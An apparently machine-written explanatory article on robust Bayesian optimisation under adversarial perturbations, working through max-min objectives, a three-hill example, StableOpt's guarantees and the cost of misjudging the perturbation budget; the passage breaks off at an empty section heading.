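# Robust optimisation with known and unknown adversarial perturbations

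## What must a robust optimiser be told about the perturbation?

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation that looks for a decision whose result stays good even if the decision or the conditions around it change within stated limits, whereas ordinary optimisation looks only for the best result. Engineers use it for designs that are developed in a simulator but must work in the real world, and the same mathematics appears in finance, logistics, control and medicine. Its usual form ranks decisions by their worst possible outcome, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed from 1939 onwards.

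Most of the difficulty is in setting the limits on the perturbation, because the person who sets them often has only a rough idea of how large it will be.

### The max-min objective

A decision maker picks a decision $x$ from a set $X$. An objective function $f$ assigns it a result $f(x)$, and larger results are better. An adversary then adds a perturbation $\delta$, so that the decision maker gets $f(x+\delta)$ instead of $f(x)$. The adversary has a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation it can make as measured by some distance $d$. All the perturbations that a method guards against form its uncertainty set, which some papers call an ambiguity set. If the method guards against exactly what the budget allows, the set is

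$$\Delta_\varepsilon(x)=\{x'-x : x'\in X,\ d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The worst-case value of a decision is the lowest result that any of these perturbations can produce, and robust optimisation chooses the decision for which that value is highest:

$$V_\varepsilon(x)=\min_{\delta\in\Delta_\varepsilon(x)} f(x+\delta),\qquad x^*_\varepsilon\in\arg\max_{x\in X}V_\varepsilon(x).$$

This is the max-min objective. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) studies it for functions that have no known formula and that a learner can explore only by taking noisy samples.

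The formula describes a game in which the decision maker moves first and the adversary replies after seeing the move. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for decisions such as a doctor's choice of treatment, where a cholesterol reading may vary. The adversary is a technical device rather than a real opponent. If a decision does tolerably against the worst perturbation of a given size, it does at least as well against every other perturbation of that size. Where the disturbance is random and one can sample from its distribution, an alternative is to maximise the average result, as *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) does for machining error and execution noise. However, a good average does not rule out a bad result on a single draw.

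In much of classical robust optimisation, the adversary changes the problem's data but not the decision. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) describes the standard case, in which the decision maker minimises a total cost. Each item has a lowest cost, which an adversary can raise by up to a fixed amount. Each increase is expressed as a fraction of that item's maximum increase, and a budget $\Gamma$ caps the sum of these fractions. Every cost stays at its lowest when $\Gamma=0$, and all costs can reach their maximum when $\Gamma$ equals the number of items.

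### A running example

A small function with a known formula makes the later comparisons easier to follow. Let $x$ be any real number, let $d$ be ordinary distance, and let

$$f(x)=\max\bigl(0,\ 10-10|x|,\ 7-2|x-10|,\ 4-0.5|x-30|\bigr).$$

The graph has three separate hills on flat ground of height 0. Design A, at $x=0$, is on a narrow hill of height 10. Design B, at $x=10$, is on a hill of height 7 with gentler sides. Design C, at $x=30$, is on a very wide hill of height 4.

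Take A first. A perturbation of size $|\delta|\le 1$ leaves a result of $10-10|\delta|$, which falls as $|\delta|$ grows, so the adversary spends its whole budget. At $\varepsilon=1$ it reaches flat ground, and more budget gains it nothing because $f$ is never negative. The same reasoning for the other two hills gives

$$V_\varepsilon(A)=\max(0,\,10-10\varepsilon),\quad V_\varepsilon(B)=\max(0,\,7-2\varepsilon),\quad V_\varepsilon(C)=\max(0,\,4-0.5\varepsilon).$$

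These values reach 0 at budgets of 1, 3.5 and 8. No other point on a hill does better than its summit, because the adversary can push a decision that starts a distance $s$ from the summit to a distance $s+\varepsilon$. Only A, B and C therefore need comparing.

All three worst-case values fall as the budget grows, and Harikumar and colleagues prove that no worst-case value can rise with the budget. They show this by noting that a larger budget still permits every perturbation the smaller one did, and a minimum over more options cannot be higher. Testing a decision against perturbations that are too small therefore tends to make it look safer than it is.

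### Why some limit has to exist

Without a budget, an adversary can choose any $\delta$ and move every decision to the lowest point of $f$. All decisions then have the same worst-case value, so the max-min objective cannot rank them. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) gives an example with two options, worth 0 and 1, in which learning fails as well. An adversary strong enough to replace one option with the other turns every choice into the option worth 0, so the learner never observes the better one, however many rounds go by. In the running example, even a finite budget of 8 is enough to bring any decision down to 0.

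The perturbation must have a limit, but this doesn't mean the learner must know it. Saday and colleagues assume that the adversary has a budget $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, which may change from round to round, and they do not give this budget to their algorithms. Methods in this field differ mostly in what they assume the learner knows about the limit, and hardly at all in whether they assume one exists.

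The limit can also apply to the number of perturbations rather than their size. When an adversary falsifies measurements, the usual protection assumes a cap on the total size of the falsifications. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, object that one catastrophic sensor failure can exceed any such cap. They instead limit how many measurements are falsified and allow each falsification to be infinitely large. One of their algorithms still learns over $T$ rounds when that number grows no faster than about $T^{1/4}$, and the other when it grows no faster than about $T^{1/7}$.

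### The things a method may or may not be told

The most basic information is where the perturbation enters. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, sort earlier work by whether the perturbation affects the input or the output, whether it affects every sample or only the final recommendation, and whether it is random or adversarial.

In the 2018 formulation of Bogunovic and colleagues, the adversary perturbs the decision only at deployment, not during the search. For example, an engineer tunes a robot in simulation, choosing exactly which settings to try, and the real robot then behaves a little differently. *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also assumes exact control during the search. For Saday and colleagues, the adversary is active throughout. It moves each sampled decision, and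 the learner then sees both the point actually sampled and a noisy result from that point. Because the learner sees this point, every sample is still valid evidence about $f$, even though the learner did not choose where to take it.

The perturbation can also affect the context, meaning the circumstances the decision has to suit. In a simulated diabetes test by Saday and colleagues, the algorithm chooses an insulin dose after the patient announces the carbohydrates in a meal, and the patient then eats a different amount. The standard deviation of the error corresponds to roughly two slices of bread. *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (2024) covers such cases with a function $f(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a quantity the decision maker can't control. A perturbed decision is then the special case $f(x+\theta)$.

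Finally, the adversary may falsify the reward that the learner observes instead of changing the decision. Design A still delivers 10 when somebody misreports its result, so the learner should still look for A, and the only danger is that false readings hide it. A learner that defends perfectly against false readings would therefore end up at A, on the tall, narrow hill, where shifting the decision by one unit reduces the reward to zero.

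The optimiser must also be told how to measure the distance between two decisions. Bogunovic and colleagues allow this distance $d$ to be any function of the two decisions, even one that is not a metric, so the user has to choose it. In one of their test problems, a robot pushes an object, and the inputs are the robot's position and the duration of the push. To protect against errors in both, a user would have to decide how large an error in duration is equivalent to one unit of error in position. Each answer gives a different uncertainty set for the same nominal budget.

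The optimiser must also be told the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Bogunovic and colleagues assume that the distance and $\varepsilon$ are given with the problem, although they add that a user might also tune $\varepsilon$. Eight years later, Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, still work with a known distance function and a constant perturbation size, and Harikumar and colleagues leave the level to the user. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that the user needs some understanding of the structure of the uncertainty set. Fairbrother and colleagues write that, after more than twenty years of research on budgeted sets, how to build one from data in a principled way remains largely unknown. Their method fits a set to a list of observed cost scenarios and bounds the loss from using the fitted set in place of the list. In the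 case they illustrate, the resulting solution has a worst-case cost at most 1.56 times the best attainable. This guarantee is useful to anyone who has such a list, but it does not help against an adversary who has not yet acted.

A budget may also vary over time, and the adversary may know more or less about the learner's choices and the objective. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversary see each choice before corrupting the reward. The 2020 paper by Bogunovic and colleagues lets it see only the probabilities with which the learner will choose, so it cannot be sure what a randomising learner will do. Saday and colleagues test three strategies for an adversary that perturbs decisions. One picks a permitted perturbation at random, one aims for the point that looks worst under a cautious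 estimate from the learner's own model, and one knows $f$ and always finds the true worst point.

A worst-case value covers all such strategies at once, so a max-min method needs no information about them. Covering them all also makes the method pessimistic. If a random perturbation is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, design A returns 5 on average, but its worst-case value at that budget is 0.

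| Work | What the adversary changes | What limits it | What the user gives the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues (2018) | The final decision | A budget for the perturbation | Distance and budget |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | The final decision | A constant perturbation size | Distance and size |
| Harikumar and colleagues (2026) | A variable that affects the outcome | A radius around its recorded value | The radius |
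| Saday and colleagues (2025) | Each sampled decision, or the context | A budget that may vary by round | Distance and a target, no budget |
| Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) | Observed rewards | Total size over all rounds | The total, or nothing in the hardest variant |
| Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) | Observed rewards | Total size over all rounds | The total |
| Ezzerg and colleagues (2025) | Observed rewards | Number of falsified rewards | The number |

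### Two yardsticks

One way to score a decision is by its worst-case value, the result it guarantees at a given budget, with higher values being better. The other is by whether it reaches a target $\tau$ that the decision maker considers good enough, that is, whether $f(x+\delta)\ge\tau$. The economist Herbert Simon called the search for a good-enough outcome satisficing. Robust satisficing builds on this idea and needs no budget.

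The two scores can disagree. For someone who needs at least 4, guaranteed results of 5 and 6 are equally satisfactory, although 6 is the better worst-case value. Guarantees of 3.9 and 0 are equally inadequate, unless the size of the shortfall also matters. The appropriate score depends on what the result is for, and an experiment that reports only one score can make either family of methods look good.

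### Learning an unknown function

Everything so far has treated $f$ as known. In most of the work above, the learner has only noisy samples $y_t=f(x_t)+\text{noise}$, each of which may cost a laboratory test or a long simulation. A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that turns such samples into an estimate of $f$ at every point, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Its main ingredient is the kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that states how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other, usually more strongly the closer the points are. After $t$ samples the estimate (the posterior mean) and its variance are

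$$\mu_t(x)=\mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the observed results, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each sampled point, $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of sampled points, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the model's assumed noise variance.

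For example, suppose a single sample gave the result 1, with $\lambda=0.01$ and $k(x,x)=1$. At the sampled point, the estimate is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a point whose kernel value with the sample is 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.50 and the standard deviation rises to 0.87. Far from the sample, the estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as before any data.

Confidence bounds turn this into a range:

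$$\mathrm{ucb}_t(x)=\mu_t(x)+\beta_t\sigma_t(x),\qquad \mathrm{lcb}_t(x)=\mu_t(x)-\beta_t\sigma_t(x).$$

The upper bound is an optimistic estimate of $f$ and the lower bound is a pessimistic one. If $f$ is smooth enough in the sense the kernel defines, and $\beta_t$ is large enough, $f$ lies between the two bounds at every point and every round with high probability. The values of $\beta_t$ given by the theory tend to be very conservative. Bogunovic and colleagues used a constant multiplier of 2 in their 2018 experiments, which worked well but lost the formal guarantee.

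The variance formula does not contain $\mathbf{y}_t$, so a falsified reward can move the estimate far from the truth without changing the model's reported confidence. Bogunovic and colleagues showed in 2020 that falsifications of total size $C$ move the estimate by at most $C\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A learner who knows $C$ can therefore restore valid confidence bounds by widening them by that amount.

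Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing $f$ from the start. Simple regret is the gap between the best result and the result of the decision the learner finally recommends. Cumulative regret adds up the same gap for every decision the learner makes along the way. If $x^*$ is the best decision and the learner plays $x_1,\dots,x_T$, one per round, its cumulative regret is $T f(x^*)-\sum_{t\le T} f(x_t)$. The goal is for cumulative regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always samples where the upper bound is highest, achieves this for many smooth functions.

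Low regret in this ordinary sense says little about robustness. On a two-dimensional test function that Bogunovic and colleagues used in 2018, the best unperturbed decision scores 20.82, but a perturbation of size at most 0.5 can take it down to −22.34. The most robust decision has a worst-case value of −4.33. Adversarial regret compares worst-case values at a given budget,

$$r_\varepsilon(x)=V_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)-V_\varepsilon(x),$$

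and by this measure the decision with zero ordinary regret is 18.01 short. For a decision maker with a target, the natural counterpart is lenient regret, the sum over rounds of the amounts by which the results fell below $\tau$. Results above the target add nothing to it, and they do not make up for a shortfall in another round.

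## How does a method that knows the budget work, and what does it guarantee?

The standard method for keeping adversarial regret low is StableOpt, which Bogunovic and colleagues published in 2018. The user supplies the distance $d$, the budget $\varepsilon$ and a kernel. The algorithm takes $T$ noisy samples and recommends one decision, which an adversary may then move by up to $\varepsilon$. No adversary acts during the search, so StableOpt uses its confidence bounds to simulate the adversary.

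Bogunovic and colleagues call the adversarial regret $r_\varepsilon(x)$ the $\varepsilon$-regret. It depends on the budget as well as the decision. In the running example, design B has a regret of 0 and design C a regret of 1.5 when the budget is 1. When the budget is 3, the two values are swapped.

### One round of StableOpt

Each round $t$ has four steps.

1. Choose the decision with the highest worst-case upper bound, $\tilde x_t=\arg\max_{x}\min_{\delta\in\Delta_\varepsilon(x)}\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x+\delta)$. The budget enters here, because it fixes which perturbations the minimum covers.
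2. Simulate the attack on that decision by finding the permitted perturbation that leads to the lowest lower bound, $\delta_t=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)}\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta)$. The budget enters again, as the limit on how far the simulated adversary can reach.
3. Sample $f$ at the perturbed point $\tilde x_t+\delta_t$, and not at $\tilde x_t$ itself.
4. Add the result to the data and recompute the estimate and both confidence bounds.

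StableOpt samples and updates without using the budget, but uses it again to choose the final recommendation. After $T$ rounds, it returns whichever of $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_T$ had the highest worst-case lower bound over perturbations up to $\varepsilon$.

The three hills show why the algorithm is optimistic in its choice and pessimistic in its attack. In this example, the budget is 1 and earlier samples have pinned down each summit to within 0.4. To keep the example small, the adversary can only leave a decision alone or move it exactly one unit left or right, and each sample narrows the bounds only at the point sampled. (A real Gaussian process would narrow them nearby as well.) The table gives some possible confidence bounds after those earlier samples.

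| Design | One unit left | Summit | One unit right | Worst-case upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 to 9 | 9.6 to 10.4 | −3 to 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 to 7 | 6.6 to 7.4 | 3 to 8 | 7 |
| C | 1 to 6 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2 to 5 | 4.4 |

StableOpt first chooses A, which might still guarantee 8. A's lowest lower bound is −3, one unit to the right, so the algorithm samples there and gets a result near 0. The upper bound at that point drops to about 0.4, which rules out A. The algorithm next chooses B and samples one unit to the left, where the result is near 5 and the bounds narrow to 4.6 and 5.4. It then chooses B again, whose lowest lower bound is now the 3 on its right, and a sample there also gives about 5. B now guarantees at least 4.6, while C can guarantee at most 4.4, so three samples are enough to show that B has the best guarantee of the three, without any sample on the slopes of C.

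A decision with a high worst-case upper bound is either good or poorly understood, so choosing it is useful either way. A learner that chose by lower bounds would have picked B every time. B is the right choice here, but the table is also consistent with A's hill being wide enough to guarantee 7.5. If it had been, the learner would never have discovered it.

The attack, unlike the choice of decision, should be pessimistic, so the simulated adversary looks for the lowest lower bound. If it looked for the lowest upper bound instead, then after the second round it would keep returning to the left of B, where the upper bound is 5.4, although the point on the right might be worth as little as 3. A learner that skipped the attack and sampled the chosen decision itself would do even worse. It would choose A, confirm that the summit is worth about 10, learn nothing about the slopes and choose A again.

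### The number of samples it needs

The guarantee depends on how much $T$ samples can reveal about $f$. The usual measure is the maximum information gain,

$$\gamma_T=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\tfrac12\log\det\bigl(\mathbf I+\lambda^{-1}\mathbf K_T\bigr),$$

with the noise variance $\lambda$ and the kernel matrix $\mathbf K_T$ as before. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $k(x,x)=1$, a single sample gives a gain of 2.31. A second sample at the same point raises this only to 2.65, but one far away raises it to 4.62. If the kernel makes $f$ very smooth, most points soon have a sampled neighbour, and $\gamma_T$ grows slowly.

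Let $S$ be an upper limit on the size of $f$ in the norm that the kernel defines, which also limits how sharply $f$ can vary. Let $\xi$ be the probability of failure that the user accepts. Bogunovic and colleagues set the width of the confidence bounds to

$$\beta_t=S+\sqrt{2\lambda\bigl(\gamma_{t-1}+\log(e/\xi)\bigr)}$$

and prove that StableOpt's recommendation has an $\varepsilon$-regret of at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\xi$, once

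$$\frac{T}{\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1}{\eta^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\log(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

This condition does not depend on the budget $\varepsilon$, so by this bound, guarding against large perturbations takes no more samples than guarding against small ones. However, the regret that the theorem controls does depend on $\varepsilon$. A user who enters a radius other than the true budget gets the same guarantee for the regret at that radius, which may be the wrong regret to minimise.

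For the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2)$, which describes very smooth functions, the condition becomes explicit. With $p$ decision variables, and ignoring constants and some minor logarithmic factors, about

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Bigl(\log\frac1\eta\Bigr)^{2p}$$

samples are enough. Halving the permitted regret multiplies this number by four and by a further factor from the logarithm, which grows with the number of variables. Going from $\eta=0.01$ to $0.005$ takes about 5.3 times as many samples with one variable, 7 times with two and 9.3 times with three.

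### Why the proof works

The argument is short, and it uses both halves of the algorithm. Assume that $f$ lies between its confidence bounds everywhere, which happens with probability at least $1-\xi$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
r_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)&\le \min_{\delta}\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x^*_\varepsilon+\delta)-\min_{\delta}\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta)\\
&\le \min_{\delta}\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta)-\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t)\\
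&\le \mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t)-\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t)\\
&=2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces the two worst-case values with an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. The second line holds because no decision, including the true robust optimum $x^*_\varepsilon$, has a higher worst-case upper bound than the optimistic choice $\tilde x_t$, and because the lower bound is, by definition, lowest at the pessimistic attack $\delta_t$. The third line holds because a minimum is no larger than the value at any particular perturbation.

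The regret in a round is thus at most the width of the confidence interval at the point StableOpt samples next. A large regret requires a wide interval there, and the sample then narrows it. The regret cannot stay large, because a standard result limits the total uncertainty at the sampled points: $2\sum_t\sigma_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t)\le\sqrt{C_1T\gamma_T}$. The average regret is therefore at most $\beta_T\sqrt{C_1\gamma_T/T}$, and at least one round does no worse than the average. The learner cannot observe its regret, but it can find a round that meets this bound by choosing the decision with the highest worst-case lower bound, which also has the smallest pessimistic estimate of regret.

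### Could another method need far fewer samples?

To show that no algorithm can do much better, Bogunovic and colleagues construct functions that are hard to tell apart. Each is nearly flat except for a narrow valley of depth $2\eta$. Every decision within $\varepsilon$ of the bottom is bad because the adversary can push it there. The usual construction in ordinary optimisation, a flat function with one narrow bump that the learner must find, would not work here because the adversary would push any decision off the bump, leaving all decisions about equally bad.

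To detect a valley of that depth under noise of variance $\lambda$, a learner needs on the order of $\lambda/\eta^2$ samples in the right place, and there are many places to check. The smoothness of $f$ limits how narrow the valley can be, and hence how many places there are. For the squared exponential kernel, the count gives a lower bound of order

$$\frac{\lambda}{\eta^2}\Bigl(\log\frac{S}{\eta}\Bigr)^{p/2}.$$

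Bogunovic and colleagues say this nearly matches StableOpt's upper bound. The main factor, $1/\eta^2$, does match, but the logarithmic factors differ by more than "nearly" suggests. At $\eta=0.01$ with $S=1$, the gap is a factor of about 98 for two variables and about 965 for three, ignoring constants.

In the valley construction, a learner that takes no samples and recommends a random point will usually miss the bad region, so the 2018 lower bound applies only to algorithms that must succeed with probability very close to one. The region is small when $\varepsilon$ is small or there are many variables. In a three-dimensional unit cube with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it fills less than half a percent of the volume.

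Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, fix this with a different set of functions, where the adversary can push most decisions down to $-2\eta$ and only one small region looks safe. That region may contain a narrow spike down to $-4\eta$. The learner must recommend a point inside the region if there is no spike, and a point outside if there is one. Guessing no longer helps, so the learner has to check every place where the spike could be. The same lower bound holds for any required success probability above two thirds, with an extra factor of $\log(1/\xi)$ for learners that must fail only rarely.

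Both lower bounds have the same form as those for ordinary optimisation with no adversary. As $\eta$ shrinks, the number of samples needed to find a robust decision with a known budget therefore grows about as fast as the number needed to find the ordinary maximum.

### What happened in the experiments

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with four simpler methods. GP-UCB searches for the ordinary maximum. MaxiMin-GP-UCB chooses a decision as StableOpt does but samples it without perturbing it. Stable-GP-UCB samples where GP-UCB would, and Stable-GP-Random samples at random. Both then use StableOpt's rule to pick their recommendation.

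The clearest test uses the two-variable polynomial mentioned earlier, on a grid of 10,000 points. Perturbations of size up to 0.5 can lower the function's value from 20.82 to −22.34 at the ordinary maximum, but to no less than −4.33 at the robust optimum. Each method started from the same ten random points and ran for 100 rounds, and the experiment was repeated 100 times. StableOpt had clearly the lowest average $\varepsilon$-regret. In the later rounds the other methods recommended points close to the ordinary maximum. Two of them used StableOpt's recommendation rule, so much of StableOpt's advantage must come from where it samples.

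The polynomial's formula gives the robust optimum in this example a value of only about 0.8 when nothing perturbs it, so the decision maker gives up 20 points in the undisturbed case to gain 18 in the worst case. That trade is sensible if perturbations of size 0.5 really occur. Bogunovic and colleagues also helped the learner by fitting the kernel's settings beforehand to 500 points of the same function.

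In the robot-pushing test, the object has to end up near a target that may be in either of two places, and the score is the result for the worse one. Over 30 random pairs of targets, StableOpt did noticeably better than its competitors except in some of the earliest rounds. In the film test, a recommender looks for a group of films in which even the user's least favourite is as good as possible. The test used 1,682 films in 80 groups, and the results are averages over 500 users. Of three methods, only StableOpt found the best group. In this test, MaxiMin-GP-UCB did simulate an attack, but it evaluated the film with the lowest upper bound, which is the mistake described above for design B.

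These two tests fit the general framework if distance is defined in an unusual way. For the films, the distance is 0 between items in the same group and 1 between items in different groups. The budget is 0, so the adversary can switch freely within a group but cannot leave it.

Another test used chlorophyll measurements from Lake Zürich. The task was to find a rectangle of given depth and length with a high concentration throughout. Stable-GP-UCB performed better early on, but only StableOpt came close to the optimum by the later rounds.

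In all four tests, the uncertainty set was given in advance. The lake rectangle had a stated size, the film groups were fixed, the robot had two possible targets, and the polynomial had a budget of 0.5. Each test also scored the methods against the same set that StableOpt used. The experiments are good evidence that StableOpt searches well once it has the right set, but they do not test how to find that set.

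### Where the budget comes from

If the application does not supply $\varepsilon$, the user may have to tune it, as Bogunovic and colleagues acknowledge. Tuning requires a measure of success other than StableOpt's own guarantee. The worst-case value never rises as the budget grows, so a user who picked the $\varepsilon$ with the best guaranteed result would always choose 0, which gives no protection against perturbations.

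Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) used StableOpt as a baseline in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*. They calculated $\varepsilon$ from the true solution, and they remark that in a realistic setting nobody could determine it before running the algorithm without prior knowledge.

They also note that each choice takes a lot of computation, because StableOpt must solve a separate minimisation for every candidate decision. On the polynomial's grid, roughly 390 points lie within 0.5 of a typical point, so each choice requires checking nearly four million pairs. A computer can do that easily, but an equally fine grid in six variables would have a trillion points, and Kinnunen and colleagues left StableOpt out of their six-variable test for this reason. Bogunovic and colleagues had already suggested an approximate local search for continuous decisions, though their theorem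 assumes an exact solution.

A user who knows how likely the perturbations are can instead maximise the value at risk, which is the level that the result falls below with only a small probability $\alpha$. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) does this by treating the perturbation as random. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the method makes the same choices as StableOpt, and those choices depend only on which perturbations are possible, not on how likely each one is.

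### Faster methods with the same assumption

Robust-BPE, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2026, is the most direct improvement on StableOpt's guarantee. It collects samples in batches, which suits experiments that can run in parallel, and keeps a list of decisions that could still be the robust optimum. Within a batch, it repeatedly samples the most uncertain point that a perturbation of permitted size could reach from any decision on the list. After the batch, it removes every decision whose worst-case upper bound is below the highest worst-case lower bound. In the table above, this rule would have removed A once the sample to its right lowered A's worst-case upper bound to 0.4, because B's worst-case lower bound was already 2.

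The method chooses the sample points in each batch without using results from that batch. This independence allows narrower confidence bounds, whose width does not grow with $\gamma_T$. The bound on the final regret improves from about $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$ for StableOpt to about $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, which matches the lower bounds of Cai and Scarlett up to logarithmic factors. The method needs at most five batches for 1,000 samples and six for a million.

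The difference matters most for rougher functions, which researchers often model with a Matérn kernel. The kernel's parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness, and $\nu=5/2$ is a common choice. At that value, with two variables, halving the regret bound takes about 25 times as many samples for StableOpt and about 7 times as many for robust-BPE. With five or more variables, StableOpt's bound does not shrink as samples accumulate, whereas the bound for the newer robust-BPE still does. StableOpt may do better in practice than its proof guarantees. Ma and colleagues ran experiments only on the version of their algorithm without an adversary, so the two methods have not been compared experimentally.

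Like StableOpt, Robust-BPE needs to know the budget, which it uses to work out which points a perturbation can reach and which decisions to remove. Applied work makes the same assumption. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) recommends StableOpt's formulation because a plant rarely runs at exactly the settings in its recipe, and it starts from a specified set of deviations. *BONSAI* (2025), a robust method for systems made of several connected black-box parts, relies on physical intuition, expert knowledge or data to choose the set. It suggests re-running the final analysis with different sets to see how much the recommended design changes, and leaves a systematic way of learning the set to future work.

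## What goes wrong when the assumed budget is wrong?

A user who doesn't know the budget has to guess it. Robust optimisation then picks the decision with the best worst-case value at this assumed radius $r$. In the running example, A and B have equal worst-case values at $r=0.375$, where $10-10r=7-2r$, and B and C have equal values at $r=2$, where $7-2r=4-0.5r$. The method therefore picks A for any assumed radius below 0.375, B between 0.375 and 2, and C above 2. From 8 upwards, all three worst-case values are 0, so the method cannot rank them.

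What the user then gets depends on the true budget.

| True budget | A (assumed radius below 0.375) | B (0.375 to 2) | C (2 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

If the true budget is 1, a moderate error does no harm, because every guess between 0.375 and 2 leads to B. A guess of 0.3 leads to A and a worst-case result of 0, which is 5 less than B would give. A guess of 3 leads to C and a worst-case result of 3.5, a loss of only 1.5. Overestimating can be the worse mistake when the true budget is smaller. If it is 0.2, a guess of 3 gives 3.9 when 8 was available.

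The two errors differ more reliably in their effect on the user's expectations. At $r=0.3$ the worst-case value of A is 7, so the user expects at least 7 but may get 0. At $r=3$ the worst-case value of C is 2.5, but the user gets at least 3.5. Saday and colleagues describe the same contrast between overly optimistic and overly conservative solutions, and they measured losses from both errors in their experiments.

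This holds for any $f$. Let $V^*_r$ be the best worst-case value that any decision attains at radius $r$, and $x^*_r$ the decision that attains it. Worst-case values never rise with the budget, so the adversarial regret at the true budget $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$r_\varepsilon(x^*_r)\le V^*_\varepsilon-V^*_r\ \text{ if } r\ge\varepsilon,\qquad r_\varepsilon(x^*_r)\le V^*_r-V_\varepsilon(x^*_r)\ \text{ if } r<\varepsilon.$$

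The loss from overestimating is therefore at most the fall in the best attainable value between $\varepsilon$ and $r$. For a guess of 3 and a true budget of 1, that limit is $5-2.5=2.5$. The limit for underestimating depends on how far the chosen decision's own value falls beyond $r$, and robust optimisation doesn't account for perturbations larger than $r$.

### Inside and outside the assumed radius

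The formal guarantee is that

$$f(x^*_r+\delta)\ge V^*_r\quad\text{for every } \delta\in\Delta_r(x^*_r).$$

A robust guarantee gives the same value for every perturbation up to the assumed budget $r$, and no value for larger ones. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call this kind of guarantee "all-or-nothing". With $r=3$, for example, design C has a guaranteed value of 2.5 against a perturbation of 0.1, although its actual value would be 3.95. Against a perturbation of 3.1 it has no guaranteed value, although its actual value would be 2.45. The guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish a decision whose value declines slowly beyond $r$ from one whose value drops sharply there.

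The theorem that Bogunovic and colleagues proved for StableOpt has the same limitation, and taking more samples does nothing to correct $r$.

A method that makes fuller use of its uncertainty set can also be more fragile outside it. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, show this for adaptive policies, which fix in advance a rule for choosing the decision once the uncertain quantity is known. In the example, a planner allocates renewable power in two periods. The forecast is 2 units per period, each allocated unit is worth 1, and each unit bought from the grid to cover a shortage costs 100. The planner assumes that the forecast errors $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a combined size of at most 1.

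A fixed plan must work even if either period loses one unit of supply, so it allocates one unit in each and is worth 2. In each period, an adaptive plan allocates one unit plus a second quantity, $1+u_i$, that follows the actual supply. Its total value is $4+u_1+u_2$, which is at least 3 everywhere in the assumed set. But if supply in one period falls more than one unit below the forecast, the second quantity becomes negative, which is impossible to deliver. Under the fixed plan, the planner can still cover the same shortage from the grid, although this is expensive.

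Zhu and Bertsimas compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model matches its training data closely but predicts badly elsewhere. They propose using a larger radius for constraints that must never fail. Supply cannot fall below zero, so an error of $-2$ is the worst possible. If the planner protects the ban on negative power against errors of that size, both quantities become $1+u_i/2$ and the plan is still worth 3. The larger radius therefore doesn't reduce the plan's value in this small example, which is the only case they work through. The remedy also depends on knowing a physical limit on the error.

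### The price of robustness

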